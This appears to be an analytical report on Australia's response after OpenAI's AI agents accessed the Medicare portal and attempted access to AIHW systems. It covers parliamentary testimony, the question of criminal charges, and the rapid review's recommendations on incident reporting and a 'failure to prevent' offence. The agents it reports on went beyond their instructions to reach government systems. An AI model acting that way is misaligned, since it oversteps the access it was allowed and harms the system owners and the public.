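Albanese had also referred the incident to parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. OpenAI's Jason Kwon appeared before the committee in Sydney on 6 October, but Sam Altman did not. In *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Pearlman (2026) treated Altman's absence as a way for the company to limit public attention.

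According to Bot Mutiny, Kwon repeated the apology in his opening statement and said that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that OpenAI had work to do to rebuild trust with the Australian people. He also described new internal measures to address rogue agents, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

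OpenAI's apology a week earlier had said "authorised" where Kwon said "directed". The two words relate to different parts of the offence. Saying that the access was not authorised means that Services Australia had not permitted it, which comes close to admitting that it was unlawful. "Not directed" refers to OpenAI's own instructions and amounts to a denial that anyone at the company intended the access. Kwon's wording is safer for a company that might face charges, though there may have been no legal calculation behind the change.

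Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the same hearing that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. OpenAI's assurances also rest on a search of its own records.

### Whether OpenAI would face charges

On 24 September, Albanese promised "urgent advice" on whether there had been any offences and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, described this as an inquiry into whether OpenAI could be criminally charged. Albanese also said, "There will obviously be legal consequences on it." The headline of Combs (2026), *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*, turned this into a promise about the company.

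According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported on 10 November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. A reporter asked Albanese that day whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Information Age reported that he did not answer directly.

The government does not appear to have published the legal advice or said whether it referred the matter to the police. The public therefore cannot tell whether the advisers found no offence, found one they could not prove, or thought a prosecution not worth pursuing. Either of the first two would be a good reason to change the law, but the third would not, because a new offence does little if the authorities choose not to use it.

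Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said in September that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that its officers should be accountable, because the hacks "could have easily been stopped" by disconnecting the computer from the internet. In November he told the Guardian that AI executives should face criminal liability because their companies were so wealthy that it was "almost impossible to fine them enough". McKay thought leaving the hack unchallenged would set a poor precedent.

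Walsh's argument about prevention is well supported, as OpenAI has since cut live internet access in the affected research environments. That shows the company could have taken more care, but section 478.1 does not punish a lack of care. His point about fines is more relevant to designing a new law than to a prosecution under the present one.

Of the sceptics, Hattie doubted that prosecutors could prove the offence, and Ciaran Martin thought the incident was getting far too much attention compared with a reported breach at the FBI. Neither argued that AI companies should be exempt from criminal law. A more general argument against charges is that OpenAI discovered the incident by searching its own records, and a prosecution could discourage other developers from searching theirs.

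In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) accepted that the software had done things its creators did not intend, but held OpenAI responsible for telling the government once it knew. This avoids most of the difficulty of judging intent, because people at OpenAI knew about the access by mid-August and controlled when to report it.

### The rapid review

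The review took less than seven weeks from its announcement to the release of its recommendations. PM&C ran it with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, ASD, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Albanese and the November media release also list the Office of AI, which is not in the terms of reference.

Services Australia helped review a response in which it had played a large part. The agency had information the others needed, but its involvement is a reason to publish the findings, which the government has withheld.

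According to the terms of reference, the aim was to decide whether legislation, governance and information-sharing were fit for responding to a cyber incident involving AI. PM&C asked for recommendations on:

- what organisations must report, to whom and above what threshold
- how federal agencies share information and escalate an incident
- what AI companies must disclose, and how they should cooperate
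- whether existing laws and penalties deter such incidents
- how to protect government systems against AI.

Part of the fourth item was whether current offences were "sufficient and effective". The government's reviewers recommended looking at criminal law reform, which suggests that they saw a gap, but their reasoning has not been published, so it is not known what they made of the difficulty Hattie described.

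### Reporting and protection for those who report

Three of the 18 recommendations are directly relevant to what went wrong in the Medicare case. Recommendation 3 is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents.

The effect of a reporting deadline would depend on when it started to run. If a developer had three days from discovering an incident, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare run by about 15 August, because it had documented the run by 12 August in Australian time. That would have been 57 days after the access instead of 83. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before discovery.

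Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of supporting prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as protection for disclosures by AI developers and others, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Those protections restrict how the government can use information that an organisation volunteers to its cyber agencies, so that asking for help does not simply give a regulator a case against the organisation. They do not excuse the underlying conduct.

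OpenAI at first decided not to disclose its agents' failed attempts on AIHW. A rule that covered near misses could require the company to disclose such attempts.

### A "failure to prevent" offence

Under Recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department would consider options for criminal law reform, in consultation with the federal police, Home Affairs and other agencies. One option is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Another is a separate offence for a company that develops an AI model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

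Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, even if its directors knew nothing, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, used a gun comparison to explain the AI reforms, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Such an offence would remove the main obstacle to prosecution under section 478.1, because a prosecutor could prove poor precautions instead of intention and knowledge. The parties would then argue about matters on which there is already some evidence, such as OpenAI's monitoring and its decision to give an experimental model live internet access.

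The proposed offence might create a new obstacle, though. Section 478.1 requires a prosecutor to prove knowledge but not harm, while the proposed offence could require proof of harm but not knowledge, and the harm from the Medicare run was small by every official account. The incident prompted the proposal, but it might not be covered if "harmful conduct" means conduct that causes real damage. It probably would be covered if unauthorised access counts as harm in itself. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws.

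### What the government accepted and what is law

The government said that it "accepts the recommendations and has commenced work to implement them". Accepting a recommendation to consider something commits the government only to considering it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) likewise notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no reporting rule or start date. Bot Mutiny's headline, which says Australia is set to "require" incident reporting, describes the government's direction better than it describes recommendation 3.

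Ministers went further than the recommendations when they released them. They announced a new AI safety regulator with power to enforce "significant penalties", including against companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. They have not said how many hours or days companies would have. According to the Guardian, the government is also considering a duty to keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment. Including development is important because the agent at the portal ran on an internal model, and a law that covered only released products would not have applied to it.

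The government plans to include these measures in a bill in 2027. The plan predates the review, as Albanese mentioned his government's "AI standards legislation" when he announced the incident. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported the next day that new laws starting in 2027 might include mandatory breach reporting. On 1 December, Information Age still gave 2027 as the date for the legislation and said the incident had given the government "more fuel" for it.
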